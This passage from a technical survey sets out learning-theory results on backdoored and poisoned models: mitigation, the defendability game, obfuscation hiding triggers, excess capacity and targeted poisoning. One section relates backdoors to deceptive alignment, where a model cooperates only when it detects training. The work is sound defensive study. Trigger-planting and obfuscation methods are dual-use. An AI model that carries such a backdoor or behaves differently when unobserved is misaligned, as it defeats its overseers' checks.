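A mitigator might check whether its inputs are uniform and stop if they aren't. Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, prove a related lower bound for learners that have both samples and queries. Such a learner may refuse to answer only if the inputs lack the assumed distribution, and any hypothesis it outputs must be nearly as good as the best function in the class. It can be at most polynomially faster than a learner that uses only samples and assumes the distribution without checking it.

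To see why, suppose someone has samples with uniform inputs and wants to know whether the labels follow a rule in the class or are pure noise. For each input they flip a coin and keep the sample only if the coin matches its label. They then give the learner the samples they kept and answer its queries with coin flips too.

If the labels are noise, the surviving inputs are still uniform, so the learner has to answer, and its hypothesis is wrong about half the time. If the labels follow a rule, all the surviving examples follow it too, and the learner either finds an accurate hypothesis or refuses because the surviving inputs are no longer uniform. Either response shows that the labels weren't noise. The coin flips carry no information about the rule, so the queries contribute nothing, and an earlier theorem converts any test of this kind into a learner that uses only samples.

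If sparse parities with noise are hard to learn, this removes the large advantage that queries give for juntas and shallow decision trees. Lange and Qiao also prove, without any such assumption, that no efficient algorithm that uses queries only to estimate averages can include the check for classes like these. They count the Kushilevitz–Mansour algorithm, which Goldwasser and colleagues use in their global mitigator, as an algorithm of this type.

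The result applies only partly to backdoors, because Lange and Qiao's learner must answer whenever the inputs are uniform, even if the labels are pure noise. The tax office could also refuse when the labels are far from every function in the class. A learner with that option could refuse in both of the cases above, and the proof would no longer work. No lower bound published up to October 2026 seems to settle how hard checking would be for an actual mitigator.

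### Labels with no pattern

Uniform inputs alone don't let a mitigator use substantially less data than a learner; the labels need structure too. Goldwasser and colleagues show this with a rule picked at random from all possible rules on n bits, so that one input's label gives no information about any other's. The best a mitigator can do is record the labels it has seen and guess the rest, and a learner with random samples can do the same. Random samples sometimes repeat, but not often while many inputs remain unseen. If a mitigator uses k samples and q queries, each at most a quarter of 2ⁿ, some learner does at least as well with O(k + q) samples on average.

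A form with 20 boxes has about 1.05 million versions. To be right 90% of the time, a classifier needs the verdicts for 80% of them, since guessing gets half of the rest right. Collecting that many verdicts takes about 839,000 queries or 1.69 million random samples. The lemma's limits are lower because they stop at half the table, and a mitigator that stays within them would get about a quarter of all forms wrong. For a form with 100 boxes, cleaning and relearning are both infeasible.

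The lemma assumes only that the mitigator is accurate when Eve is honest. Requiring security as well makes the task harder, because an office that copies verdicts from Eve's model also copies the ones she falsified. For this family, a secure global mitigator that uses no clean samples can't exist. Suppose the office accepts models with a loss of up to 10%. If two rules disagree on 20% of forms, one model can be wrong on 10% under either rule. A mitigator given only this model produces the same output whichever rule is true, so the two rules must have almost the same canonical model. Five changes of this size turn any rule into its exact opposite, so a rule and its opposite would also need similar canonical models, which is impossible because no classifier is accurate for both.

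Structure helps because any two possible rules then disagree on many forms. For example, two different parities disagree on half of all forms, so no model can be accurate for both.

Searching for a trigger can be just as slow when each query rules out only one possibility. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) construct families of H backdoored classifiers in which a defender may need H − 1 queries to find a working trigger if each answer reveals only whether the model returned the attacker's chosen label.

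### How accurate the suspect model must be

Even when the labels have structure, a model with too many errors can hide part of the rule. Take the numerical labels

y = ½x₁ + ½x₂,

for which τ = ½. Eve could supply the model ½x₂, which ignores the first box, or ½x₁, which ignores the second. Each has an average squared error of ¼, which is exactly τ². Given the first model, the Fourier mitigator lists only box 2, and given the second, only box 1. Re-estimating the coefficients can't restore a box that isn't on the list, so Eve decides which of the two boxes counts.

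Goldwasser and colleagues use an example of this form to argue that their technique needs a loss below τ², and that tolerating more would require new ideas. They don't claim that it's impossible. Their technique fails at a lower loss than the example suggests. If y = ½x₁ and Eve's loss may slightly exceed τ²/4, she can shrink the true coefficient to just under ¼ or add a false one of just over ¼. No cut-off can then accept all the true coefficients and reject all the false ones. The theorem permits a loss of τ²/36, so a sharper analysis could raise the limit by a factor of nine at most.

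For rules of logarithmic degree on n boxes, τ = 2/n and the binary version permits an error rate of 1/(36n²), which is one filing in 360,000 when n = 100. To confirm with 95% confidence that Eve's model meets this limit, the office would have to compare it with about 1.1 million audited filings and find no mistakes.

Relearning the rule would be easier. For n = 100, logarithmic degree means a degree of at most 6, so every non-zero coefficient is at least 1/32 in magnitude. If the verdicts contain no noise, about 200,000 filings are enough to identify, with 95% confidence, which of the 1.27 billion parities on up to six boxes belong to the rule. A modern graphics processor can do the calculation, which takes a few hundred trillion elementary steps. With n = 1,000, there are more than 10²¹ parities to check, so mitigation would take far less computing than relearning, but Eve's model could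 then be wrong on at most one filing in 36 million.

With 100 entries, the basic linear mitigator requires readings 2,000 times more precise than its answers. For a target of δ = 0.1, the readings must be accurate to within 0.00005 on 99% of inputs.

Polynomials are harder still, and some of the difficulty is unavoidable. The zero polynomial and 1 − |x|² already agree closely on most of the unit ball while differing by 1 at its centre. For an even degree d above 2, the zero polynomial agrees even more closely with

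p(x) = (1 − |x|²)^(d/2),

which also equals 1 at the centre.

When n = 400 and d = 4, |x|⁴⁰⁰ is uniform between 0 and 1 for a uniformly random point, so half of all points have |x|² above 0.9965 and p(x) below 0.000012. p(x) is below 0.00047 on all but one point in 80. The polynomial theorem allows a model of this degree to be arbitrarily wrong on one input in 80, so a model that always returns zero counts as accurate to within 0.00047 whichever of the two polynomials is true. A defender who only queries this model must be off by at least 0.5 at the centre in one of the two cases, which is more than a thousand times the model's error of 0.00047. For a fixed degree, the same calculation gives growth of order n^(d/2), and Goldwasser and colleagues state the general bound as n^Ω(d).

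Their own mitigator has a growth factor of 4·(80nd²)^d, which is about 3 × 10²³ for the same n and d. The factor they can guarantee is therefore far larger than the one they can show to be necessary. The lower bound also applies only to a defender who must recover the true polynomial's value. A mitigator that only has to give a canonical answer could perhaps return zero for both polynomials, and this example wouldn't rule that out.

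### What each mitigator costs

All results in the table assume uniform inputs. The sample counts exclude the filings the office needs to check Eve's accuracy, and the query counts for the linear and polynomial mitigators are per prediction.

| Class | Assumption about labels | Clean samples | Queries | Accuracy required of the suspect model | Cost of relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-heavy functions, binary labels | Some τ-heavy function with outputs ±1 errs on at most a share ε₀ | O((s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − 4ε₀))) | Polynomial in n, 1/τ and s | Errs on at most ε₀ ≤ (τ/12)² | Varies; 2^O(n/log n) time for noisy parities with the best known algorithm |
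| Degree at most log₂ n, binary labels | As above, with τ = 2/n | O(n²(s + log n) / (ε₁ − 4ε₀)) | Polynomial in n and s | Errs on at most 1/(36n²) | About n^(log n) time with the low-degree algorithm |
| Linear, basic | Within δ/(20n) of an affine function on 99% of the population | None | At most 640s | Within δ/(20n) on 99% | On the order of n samples |
| Linear, unbiased | Affine function plus symmetric noise of scale about δ/n or less | s | 2s | Within δ/n on 90% | On the order of n samples |
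| Polynomial of degree d | Within δ₁/(4(80nd²)^d) of a polynomial on all but 1/(20d) of the population | None | s(d + 1) | Within δ₁/(4(80nd²)^d) on all but 1/(20d) | n^Ω(d) samples |

The first two mitigators save computing time, while the other three save audited filings.

### Real data

This theory may not apply to real data, because real inputs aren't uniformly distributed. Photographs, for example, occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Nobody knows, either, whether real labels lie close to a parity, a shallow decision tree or a polynomial.

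Feldman's theorem answers part of this objection. Every black-box mitigator that is much faster than relearning must assume something about the inputs, so Goldwasser and colleagues can't be faulted for doing so. But the theorem is no reason to prefer uniformity over other assumptions. It rules out only methods that work for every distribution, so it would not apply to a mitigator built for distributions that resemble real data, though nobody has built one.

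Goldwasser and colleagues claim only "(preliminary) rigorous evidence" that random self-reducibility could one day lead to effective mitigation in real models. The noisy parity example supports the claim that removal without detection is possible in principle and can require far fewer resources than relearning. The evidence about real models is much weaker. They test no trained network, and at n = 100 their accuracy requirements are so strict that an office with enough data to check them could usually train its own model. The objection therefore seems right about present practice, though it doesn't show that the approach will never work in practice.

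Feldman's theorem also applies only to defenders who query the model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether, without assumptions about the inputs, a defender who can read the code and weights could do better than relearning. Christiano and colleagues' result for polynomial-size circuits, however, shows that such access isn't always enough.

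## Flagging the trigger when an input arrives: defence compared with learning

The tax office may not need to clean Eve's model if it can recognise a trigger when one arrives. It could then send that filing to an auditor and let the model handle the rest. Christiano and colleagues (ITCS 2025) modelled this task as a game between an attacker and a defender. In this game, the defender can read the whole model and needs no audited filings, but the attacker can't choose the trigger.

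### The game

Both players know a class F of functions that label each n-bit input 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The attacker also knows the defender's method. The game has five steps.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A referee draws the trigger, x*, at random from D and shows it to the attacker.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from F. It must disagree with f at x* but agree almost everywhere else, so that Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε when x comes from D.
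4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input x, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting when the coin selects f or rejecting when it selects f*. An attacker who breaks the rule in step 3 loses whenever the coin selects f*. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. A confidence of 50% is no better than guessing.

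The defender can also draw more random inputs from D, but their labels come from the function the referee handed over, which may be the altered one.

The function f stands for the model an honest Eve would have delivered. If the office could work out f's verdict on a filing, it could tell whether the filing was the trigger, because the delivered model agrees with f on ordinary filings and disagrees with it on the trigger. Conversely, if the office could tell whether the filing was the trigger, it could work out f's verdict, because with only two labels a changed verdict must be the opposite of the original.

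### Why the trigger has to be random

Suppose all forms are equally likely and each function in the class labels exactly one form as fraudulent. This class has VC dimension 1, so it should be very easy to defend.

If the attacker sees the trigger x* before choosing f, they can pick an f that singles out x* and an f* that singles out some other random form. Whether the defender receives f or f*, the function singles out one random form, and the form to judge is an unrelated random one. The two cases look identical, so no defender can win more than half the time, even with unlimited computing power. The attacker has removed a backdoor from f instead of adding one to f*, and the defender cannot tell which function came first.

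The actual rules prevent this because the attacker has to commit to f before the random trigger x* is drawn. f will almost certainly pass x*, so the attacker has to choose the f* that flags only x*. The defender can therefore reject whenever the model classifies the given form as fraudulent, and will almost never be wrong.

### How much the attacker may alter

Let d be the VC dimension of F. For a defender with unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

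max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means a quantity between two fixed multiples of dε. In their proof, the failure probability is between (d − 1)ε/2 and 15dε, as long as these are below 1/2. The confidence therefore approaches 100% exactly when dε shrinks to zero, which theorists write as ε = o(1/d).

With d = 100, if an attacker can alter one filing in 100,000, the best defender's confidence is between 98.5% and 99.95%. If the attacker can alter one filing in 100, no defender's confidence can exceed 50.5%.

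The class of secret lists of at most 100 names, which has VC dimension 100, shows why the limit is near 1/d. Suppose the population is 100 people, and the attacker tosses a coin for each one to decide who is on the list. When the referee names one of them as the trigger, the attacker removes that person if they are on the list and adds them if they are not. The list is still uniformly random, so it gives the defender no clue.

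Each person is 1% of this population, so the attack needs ε to be at least 1/100. If ε is smaller, the attacker can make one person's filings very common, leave that person's status unchanged, and give each of the other 99 people a share ε of the population. The trigger is then one of those 99 with probability 99ε, and the defender loses half of those games.

### Relearning from the model's own labels

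When ε is small enough, the defender can win by learning f again from the suspect model. Christiano and colleagues adapted this method from work by Hanneke and colleagues (2022) on targeted data poisoning. The defender draws m − 1 random inputs, labels them with the suspect model, and uses them to predict the label of the input in question. The defender does this r times, with fresh inputs each time, and rejects if more than half of the predictions contradict the model.

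The prediction step uses a 1994 algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. It predicts the label of a new random input from m − 1 correctly labelled examples, with an error probability of at most d/m.

The method works because the altered inputs are rare. Suppose ε = 0.0001 and each round uses 200 samples. The chance that a round includes any altered input is at most 200 × 0.0001, or 2%. In at least 98% of rounds, all 200 labels are the ones f would have given, so the prediction is the same as if Eve had never changed the model.

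Repetition makes it extremely unlikely that contaminated rounds decide the vote. It helps less with the algorithm's own mistakes, because every round predicts the label of the same input, and some inputs may be hard to predict from almost any sample. If d = 10, the algorithm's average error is at most 10/201, or about 5%. By Markov's inequality, at most 20% of inputs can have an error rate of 25% or more. The proof then guarantees only about 85% confidence.

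Larger samples help up to a point. With 2,000 samples a round, up to 20% of rounds may include an altered input, still a safe minority, and the guaranteed confidence rises to about 98.5%. With 10,000 samples, most rounds could include one, and the vote would be useless. The proof therefore sets m at about 1/(5ε).

Using 2,000 rounds brings the chance that contamination spoils the vote below one in 20,000, but the office would have to run Eve's model four million times for each filing unless it reused the samples. The prediction algorithm also takes exponential time, so this version mainly shows what is possible in principle.

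Christiano and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't relearn the function. The defender draws one function h from the class, with probability proportional to

P(h)·exp(−m·|h − f′|),

where f′ is the suspect model, |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which the two disagree, and P is a suitable starting distribution. The defender rejects if h and f′ disagree on the given input. Since f and f* are so similar, switching between them changes the probability of drawing any particular h by a factor of at most exp(2mε). For m = 1/ε that is about 7.4. This limit resembles the one in differential privacy, and it holds even though the attacker chose f* with the trigger in mind.

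The guaranteed confidence is slightly lower, at 1 − O(dε·log(1/(dε))), but the defender needs only one draw. Christiano and colleagues think this approach is more promising for real models, because a defender might approximate the draw by randomly changing the suspect model's weights.

### Efficient learning gives efficient defence

Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if, for some fixed polynomial p, a method running in time polynomial in n and 1/δ achieves confidence 1 − δ whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ). The limit on ε is necessary because even unlimited computing time can't help when dε is large.

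Every class with an efficient PAC learner is efficiently defendable. The defender replaces the slow prediction algorithm with the learner and sets the learner's error and failure tolerances to δ/12 each. The resulting hypothesis is wrong on a random input with probability at most δ/6. The learner needs a polynomial number of samples, so if ε is small enough, few rounds include an altered input. About 200·ln(1/δ) rounds are enough, or roughly 920 for δ = 0.01.

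The converse is false, at least for artificial classes, because some can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. One example is a class of 2ⁿ functions whose values come from a huge random table. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose, and a defender who always accepts wins. But no polynomial-time learner can approximate most of these functions.

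This defence is trivial, since no attack is possible. Christiano and colleagues therefore add functions that match the random table except at one input, for which the function's description lists the output separately. The attacker can now plant a backdoor, but the defender can read the description and check whether the input has its own entry. This class is still impossible to learn efficiently.

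These examples need either a random table of exponential size or an oracle that supplies its entries. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the table, but they have no natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They suggest circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits, but whether they are defendable remains open.

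### Decision trees: checking one path

Decision trees are a natural class for which defence takes much less computation than learning, provided the inputs are uniformly distributed. Each input follows a path through the tree to a leaf, which gives the input's label. If the path tests k different bits, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs reaches that leaf.

Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after k boxes in the original tree and after k* boxes in the altered one. Every form that matches the trigger on all of these boxes gets the same verdict as the trigger from each tree, so the trees disagree on all such forms. These forms make up at least 2^−(k + k*) of the population. The attacker may change the verdict on at most a share ε of the population, so k + k* must be at least log₂(1/ε).

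The trigger's path must therefore be long in at least one of the trees. It is unlikely to be long in the original, because the trigger is random and a tree with few leaves sends few random forms to deep leaves, so the long path is probably in the altered tree. For trees with at most s leaves, the defender measures the depth the input reaches in the given tree and rejects the input if 2^−depth is at most δ/s. This gives a confidence of at least 1 − δ whenever ε < δ²/s².

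For example, suppose trees have at most 64 leaves and δ = 0.05, and the defender rejects any form whose path tests 11 or more boxes. The original tree has at most 64 leaves that deep, and each receives at most one form in 2,048, so a random form reaches one of them with probability at most 64/2,048, or about 3.1%. If the attacker may alter fewer than one form in 1.64 million, then k + k* is at least 21. So if k is at most 10, k* is at least 11 and the defender catches the trigger.

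This takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no samples. The defender holds the tree and can query it, so they could also use the known algorithm for learning trees from chosen queries. But algorithms that learn trees generally need a number of labelled examples that grows at least in proportion to n.

The proof relies on the boxes being independent. If they aren't, a long path may lead to a very common kind of filing.

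Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the model reaches its answer. The idea doesn't extend easily to Boolean formulas, which combine inputs with AND and OR gates. Looking for gates that receive an unusual combination of signals when the trigger arrives can fail. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor at a single input in which every gate receives each combination of signals at least one-eighth of the time on random inputs. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes a part that is almost never active, so a defence might have to simplify the model before examining it.

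### When an attacker scrambles the model

An attacker can also make simplification infeasible. Christiano and colleagues prove this for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can express any efficient computation on n bits. Their proof assumes that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist. Such an obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing what it computes. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed one in 2021 from well-studied but unproved assumptions.

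The original function in the proof is a pseudorandom function with a secret key, and the altered version flips its output on one input. A defender could detect the change by finding where the circuit treats that input specially, or by working out the correct output. Obfuscation hides the special treatment, and because the function is pseudorandom, its values on other inputs don't help an efficient defender predict the correct output. So no efficient defender can win noticeably more than half the time.

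The attacker changes only one input in 2ⁿ, and the VC dimension of polynomial-size circuits is at most polynomial in n, so dε is tiny. A defender with unlimited computing time would therefore almost always win.

The theorem concerns circuits that an attacker deliberately scrambled. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce circuits scrambled in this way, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense. A capable attacker wouldn't be limited to ordinary training.

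### Flagging and mitigation compared

Christiano and colleagues describe the work of Goldwasser and colleagues as a black-box, non-realizable version of defence at the moment of use, but the two theories start from quite different assumptions.

| | Flagging the trigger | Secure mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about labels | The clean model is exactly a function in a known class | The true labels are close to a function in a known class |
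| Inputs | Any distribution; uniform for the decision-tree method | Uniform on a known domain |
| Access to the model | White-box | Black-box |
| Clean labels | None | None for some methods, some for others |
| Attacker's input | Drawn at random | Any input |
| Limit on the attacker | Alters at most a share ε of the clean model's answers | May supply any sufficiently accurate model |
| Result | Accept or reject | A clean prediction or a clean model |

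White-box access matters less than the table suggests. The voting defender uses only the model's labels on random inputs, so it would also work if Eve ran the model as a web service with fixed answers. Only methods such as the path check require white-box access.

Assuming a random trigger is a much bigger concession, because a confidence of 98.5% is an average over triggers, and the failures may fall on the same inputs every time. Eve could look for a client whose filing is hard to predict and plant the backdoor there. Goldwasser and colleagues' local mitigators would still give that client an answer close to the canonical one. But the office wouldn't learn that anything was wrong, whereas a flagged filing would give it a reason to investigate Eve.

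False alarms are another drawback of flagging. In the example with d = 10 and 2,000 samples a round, the proof allows the defender to reject up to 1% of ordinary filings. For 100 million filers, that could mean a million extra audits.

In Christiano and colleagues' game, the defender never uses the true labels, so noise in them does no direct harm. Difficulty arises when the clean model lies outside the assumed class, and no work published up to October 2026 seems to extend the game to this case. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), a thesis, deals with noisy labels in a different game, where inputs arrive in sequence, and gives results for threshold rules.

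The voting argument still works with a small change. Suppose the clean model disagrees with the best function in the class on a share γ of inputs. The defender can replace the prediction algorithm with an agnostic learner, which finds a function nearly as good as the best one. Most rounds still contain no altered input, so in those rounds the learner receives the same labels the clean model would have given. Its average error is then at most γ plus a sampling error, and the same calculation gives a failure probability of about three times that sum. With γ = 1%, the office could still be nearly 97% confident if ε were small enough to make the sampling error negligible.

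Running time is the harder problem, because some classes, such as parities, seem to be easy to learn only without noise. The efficient version of the defence would therefore cover fewer classes.

### Detecting or correcting malicious inputs

Flagging a bad input and correcting the answer to it are closely related even without a backdoor. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study a setting where an honest trainer publishes a model f, and an attacker examines f and sends an input designed to fool it. A defence by detection must flag the input unless f answers it correctly. A defence by mitigation may compute a new answer, and must either get it right or flag the input. Both must rarely flag ordinary inputs, and all parties must run in polynomial time.

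Gluch and Goldwasser prove that, for classification, a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. A detector becomes a mitigator if it returns the classifier f's answer along with its flag. A mitigator becomes a detector if it also flags every input on which its answer differs from f's. Each input has only one correct label, so f must be wrong whenever the mitigator is right and the two disagree.

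That argument fails for generative models because a prompt can have many good answers. Two models may give different correct answers, so comparing them would flag almost every prompt. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not, under several strong cryptographic assumptions.

Questions in this task have levels of difficulty, and a correct answer to a question at level k is also a question about √k levels higher. A trainer needs on the order of k samples to answer questions at level k. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions until it fails. Encryption hides the level, so a detector can't tell that a question is too hard. A mitigator doesn't need to know the level, because each question already contains the work needed to reach its level and the mitigator only has to extend that work a little.

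If the trainer used K samples, the mitigator needs only on the order of √K fresh samples, or roughly a thousand for a model trained on a million samples. Detection fails even if the detector can draw any polynomial number of samples and the attacker draws only a constant number.

These results don't apply to Eve, because they assume an honest trainer. Gluch and Goldwasser note that detection and mitigation are not clearly equivalent when the trainer may be an adversary. If the tax office finds that Eve's verdict differs from a mitigated one, either model could have made an ordinary mistake, so the difference doesn't prove that the filing is a trigger.

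*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a similar setting with an honest trainer and compares the attacker's powers with those in Christiano and colleagues' game. The attacker in that game controls the model but not the trigger, while an attacker facing an honest trainer controls only the input. Neither game covers a defender who faces Eve and her favourite client, who together control both the model and the input.

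### The motivation: models that behave well only in training

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an advanced AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs that it is in training and to stop when they are missing. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which f* misbehaves.

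They point out that a random trigger fits this case badly, because a deceptive model's triggers are not chosen at random. They also find defences based on relearning unsatisfying, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They therefore favour mechanistic defences, which might identify the part of a model that determines whether it is in training.

Developers who train a model also have information that the defender in the game lacks, including the training data. In the obfuscation proof, a defender with the original function's key could easily find the trigger. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose versions of the game in which the defender learns more about how the model was made.

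## Learning from poisoned data: the best achievable error with and without a perfect target

A tax office that trains its own model no longer has to trust Eve, but an attacker may have tampered with the archive it trains on. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives the theory behind the spam filter with the invisible pixel. It shows that such an attack can work only if the class of models has more freedom than it needs to fit the true rule. Manoj restates the theory in his thesis.

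### Room for an exception

Manoj and Blum assume that the labels are realizable and that each of the two labels covers at least 2% of the population. The attacker knows the true rule and the population distribution, and mounts a dirty-label attack on examples of one kind, using an edit that never changes the correct label. The engineer then uses empirical risk minimization, picking a function that makes the fewest mistakes on the combined clean and poisoned data. The attack succeeds if, however much clean data there is, some function in the class fits all the data perfectly and the function the engineer picks gives the attacker's label to nearly all edited inputs.

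Suppose a filing is fraudulent exactly when deductions exceed 40% of income, and the engineer uses rules whose verdict can switch up to three times as deductions rise. The attacker takes a fraudulent filing, changes its deductions to exactly 47.31% of income, and labels it "honest". A rule with three switches can flag everything above 40% except that one value. If deductions vary continuously, genuine filings have probability zero of hitting that value, so the exception doesn't reduce the rule's accuracy, but it lets through anyone who claims exactly 47.31%. To fit the poisoned filing, a rule with only one switch would have to pass everything up to 47.31%, which would contradict the clean filings between 40% and 47.31%.

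Memorization capacity measures how many such exceptions a class can hold. It is the largest k for which there are k disjoint sets of inputs such that, for every way of labelling them, some function in the class gives those labels and still agrees with the true rule with probability 1. It can't exceed the VC dimension. In the example it is at least 1, because each exception uses two switches and the true rule needs only one of the three.

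For a particular attacker, capacity counts only the sets that the attacker's edits can produce. Manoj and Blum prove that a successful attack exists exactly when this capacity is at least 1. If it is k, the attacker can plant k different triggers at once.

Whether a linear classifier is vulnerable depends on the data. Suppose a form has 1,000 entries, but many are totals of other entries, so that genuine filings occupy only a 50-dimensional subspace. The genuine filings then don't constrain the classifier in the other 950 directions, and the capacity is at least 950. An attacker can use totals that don't add up as a trigger, and may not need to know which totals should match, because a random change to the form works with high probability if the number of entries is large enough compared with the dimension of the genuine data.

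The capacity is zero for halfspaces through the origin when the data distribution covers every part of a convex region except the true boundary. A halfspace that misclassifies one input also misclassifies similar inputs, which together have positive probability, so it cannot make an exception for one input and still be correct with probability 1.

Zero capacity means that enough clean data will rule out a perfect fit to the poison, but the theorem doesn't give the amount needed. A slightly tilted halfspace might be wrong on one filing in a billion, and an archive of a million filings would probably contain none of those it gets wrong. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that leave a few training mistakes.

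### Filtering and robust learning

A more careful engineer who knows which edits are possible can sometimes detect the poison by measuring robust loss, the share of training examples a classifier gets wrong after the worst allowed edit. A poisoned filing is a fraudulent filing that has been edited and labelled "honest". A classifier with low robust loss must flag clean fraudulent filings even after the same edit, so it can't also label the poisoned filings "honest". When there are many poisoned filings, every classifier in the class therefore has a high robust loss.

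Manoj and Blum prove that a learner that can minimize the robust loss will, with high probability, either learn a classifier that resists every allowed edit or reject the training set as corrupted. The theorem assumes that the hypothesis class contains the true rule, that the allowed edits never change the label this rule assigns, and that the class of robust losses has finite VC dimension. In a small experiment on images of handwritten digits, the robust training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples.

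Rejecting the archive leaves the office without a model, so it would rather remove the poisoned filings. Manoj and Blum show that this is about as hard as learning a robust classifier directly:

- If at most a third of the archive is poisoned, a good filter gives a robust learner. The filter must keep nearly all the clean filings and leave data on which some function in the class has a low robust loss. The engineer then minimizes the robust loss on what remains.
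- If at most a sixth of the archive is poisoned, a robust learner gives a good filter. The learner must tolerate twice the actual share of poison.

The office could use a learner as a filter. It could train on half of the archive and delete from the other half every filing that the resulting classifier gets wrong under at least one edit. If all the poison were in the training half, its share there would be double its share of the whole archive, which would account for the factor of two.

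Both theorems are mainly about data. The conversions run in polynomial time only if the engineer can minimize the robust loss efficiently, which Manoj and Blum show is possible for linear classifiers with certain symmetric sets of edits. They don't supply an efficient filter, and they list finding a problem that allows both efficient filtering and efficient robust training as perhaps the most important open question.

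### An attacker with one target

An attacker can also poison an archive to get one ordinary filing misjudged, with no trigger at all. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, study an attacker who sees the whole training set and the target, and may then replace a share η of the n training examples. The learner doesn't know the target. Its error is

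Pr[ some replacement of at most ηn examples makes the learner wrong about x ],

where x is a random draw from the population. This is the share of filings that an attacker could get misjudged by aiming at one of them alone.

Because x is drawn from the population, a form whose totals don't add up has no effect on this probability. This kind of guarantee therefore covers the secret list on average, but not triggers that never occur in genuine data.

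When the labels are realizable, Hanneke and colleagues prove that the best achievable error is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension. Their learner splits the training data into about 7ηn pieces, trains a classifier on each piece and takes a majority vote. This learner resembles the voting defender in Christiano and colleagues' game, except that the pieces don't overlap. Certified defences for real datasets use the same design.

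Suppose an archive has a million filings, with d = 10 and η = 0.0001, so the attacker can replace 100 filings. The learner splits the archive into 700 pieces of roughly 1,430 filings each. The attacker can spoil at most 100 pieces, or one in seven. When trained on an unspoiled piece, the 1994 prediction algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth is wrong with probability at most 10/1,430, or 0.7%. Without an attack, therefore, Markov's inequality implies that at least a sixth of the pieces give the wrong answer for at most 6 × 0.7% = 4.2% of filings. For all other filings, fewer than a third of the votes are wrong even after the attack, so the majority is right. In general, the bound on the error is 42dη.

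No learner can do much better in the worst case, for much the same reason as in Christiano and colleagues' game. Suppose the class contains every possible labelling of ten kinds of form, and nine of them are rare, each with a share of η/2. Each rare kind appears about 50 times in the archive of a million, so an attacker who can replace 100 filings can usually relabel every filing of the target's kind, and the learner can then only guess. This argument gives a lower bound of dη/32 on the error, as long as that bound is below 1%, and it also applies to randomized learners.

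### Why noisy labels call for randomness

When labels are non-realizable, no function in the class fits them perfectly. The lowest error any function in the class can achieve, called OPT, is then above zero, and the aim is to keep the excess over OPT small. In the simplest case, everyone submits an identical form and half of the filers are lying. Because the forms are identical, any verdict is wrong half the time, so OPT is 50%.

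Suppose the archive has n = 100 million filings and the office outputs the majority verdict. The number of fraudulent filings varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 5,000. With η = 0.0001, the attacker can change 10,000 verdicts, or two standard deviations. The attacker also knows whether the target is lying, and can tip the majority to the wrong side about 98% of the time. A larger archive makes this worse, because the number of verdicts the attacker can change grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation grows only with √n.

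Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has this weakness. A sensible learner outputs "honest" if all the archived filings are honest and "fraud" if all are fraudulent. At some fraud rate in between, it must output each verdict half the time. A theorem by Talagrand then implies that an attacker can nearly always get the verdict they want by changing on the order of √(n·log n) filings. The best possible guarantee for a deterministic learner is therefore a multiple of OPT (at least 2·OPT) plus a term of order dη. Hanneke and colleagues achieve such a guarantee by using a noise-tolerant algorithm in their vote. The guarantee is useful when OPT is 1% but worthless when OPT is 50%, because the error bound is then at least 100%.

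The office can solve the problem by picking 10,000 filings at random and taking their majority. On average, the sample contains one filing that the attacker changed, and a single change reverses a majority of 10,000 less than 1% of the time.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that the office need not hide its random choices from the attacker. The office can compute the probability q that a random sample of filings would give "fraud", draw a number r between 0 and 1, and output "fraud" if r is at most q. An attacker who sees r can still move q only slightly, so the attack works only if r falls in the narrow range that q can cross. This protection requires the population to be fixed before r is drawn.

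### The optimal excess error

Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the best achievable excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. The square root appears even with a single form. A learner that works well without an attack must almost always output "honest" when 49% of filers lie and "fraud" when 51% do. With η = 0.0001, the attacker can make the fraud rate look 0.01 percentage points higher or lower, a range of 0.02 points. The interval from 49% to 51% contains 100 such ranges, so the probability of outputting "fraud" must change by roughly a hundredth, which is √η, in at least one of them.

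With d kinds of form, the attacker can use the whole allowance on the target's kind. That kind makes up 1/d of the archive, so the attacker can change a share dη of it, and the excess becomes √(dη). In the proof, the kinds have independent random fraud rates, so the learner can't infer one rate from the others. Collecting more data doesn't remove the problem, because for every learner there is a fixed population on which an attacker can force an excess of this order at infinitely many archive sizes.

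To match this bound for a finite class of m functions, Chornomaz and colleagues choose a function h at random with probability proportional to

exp(−t·L(h)),

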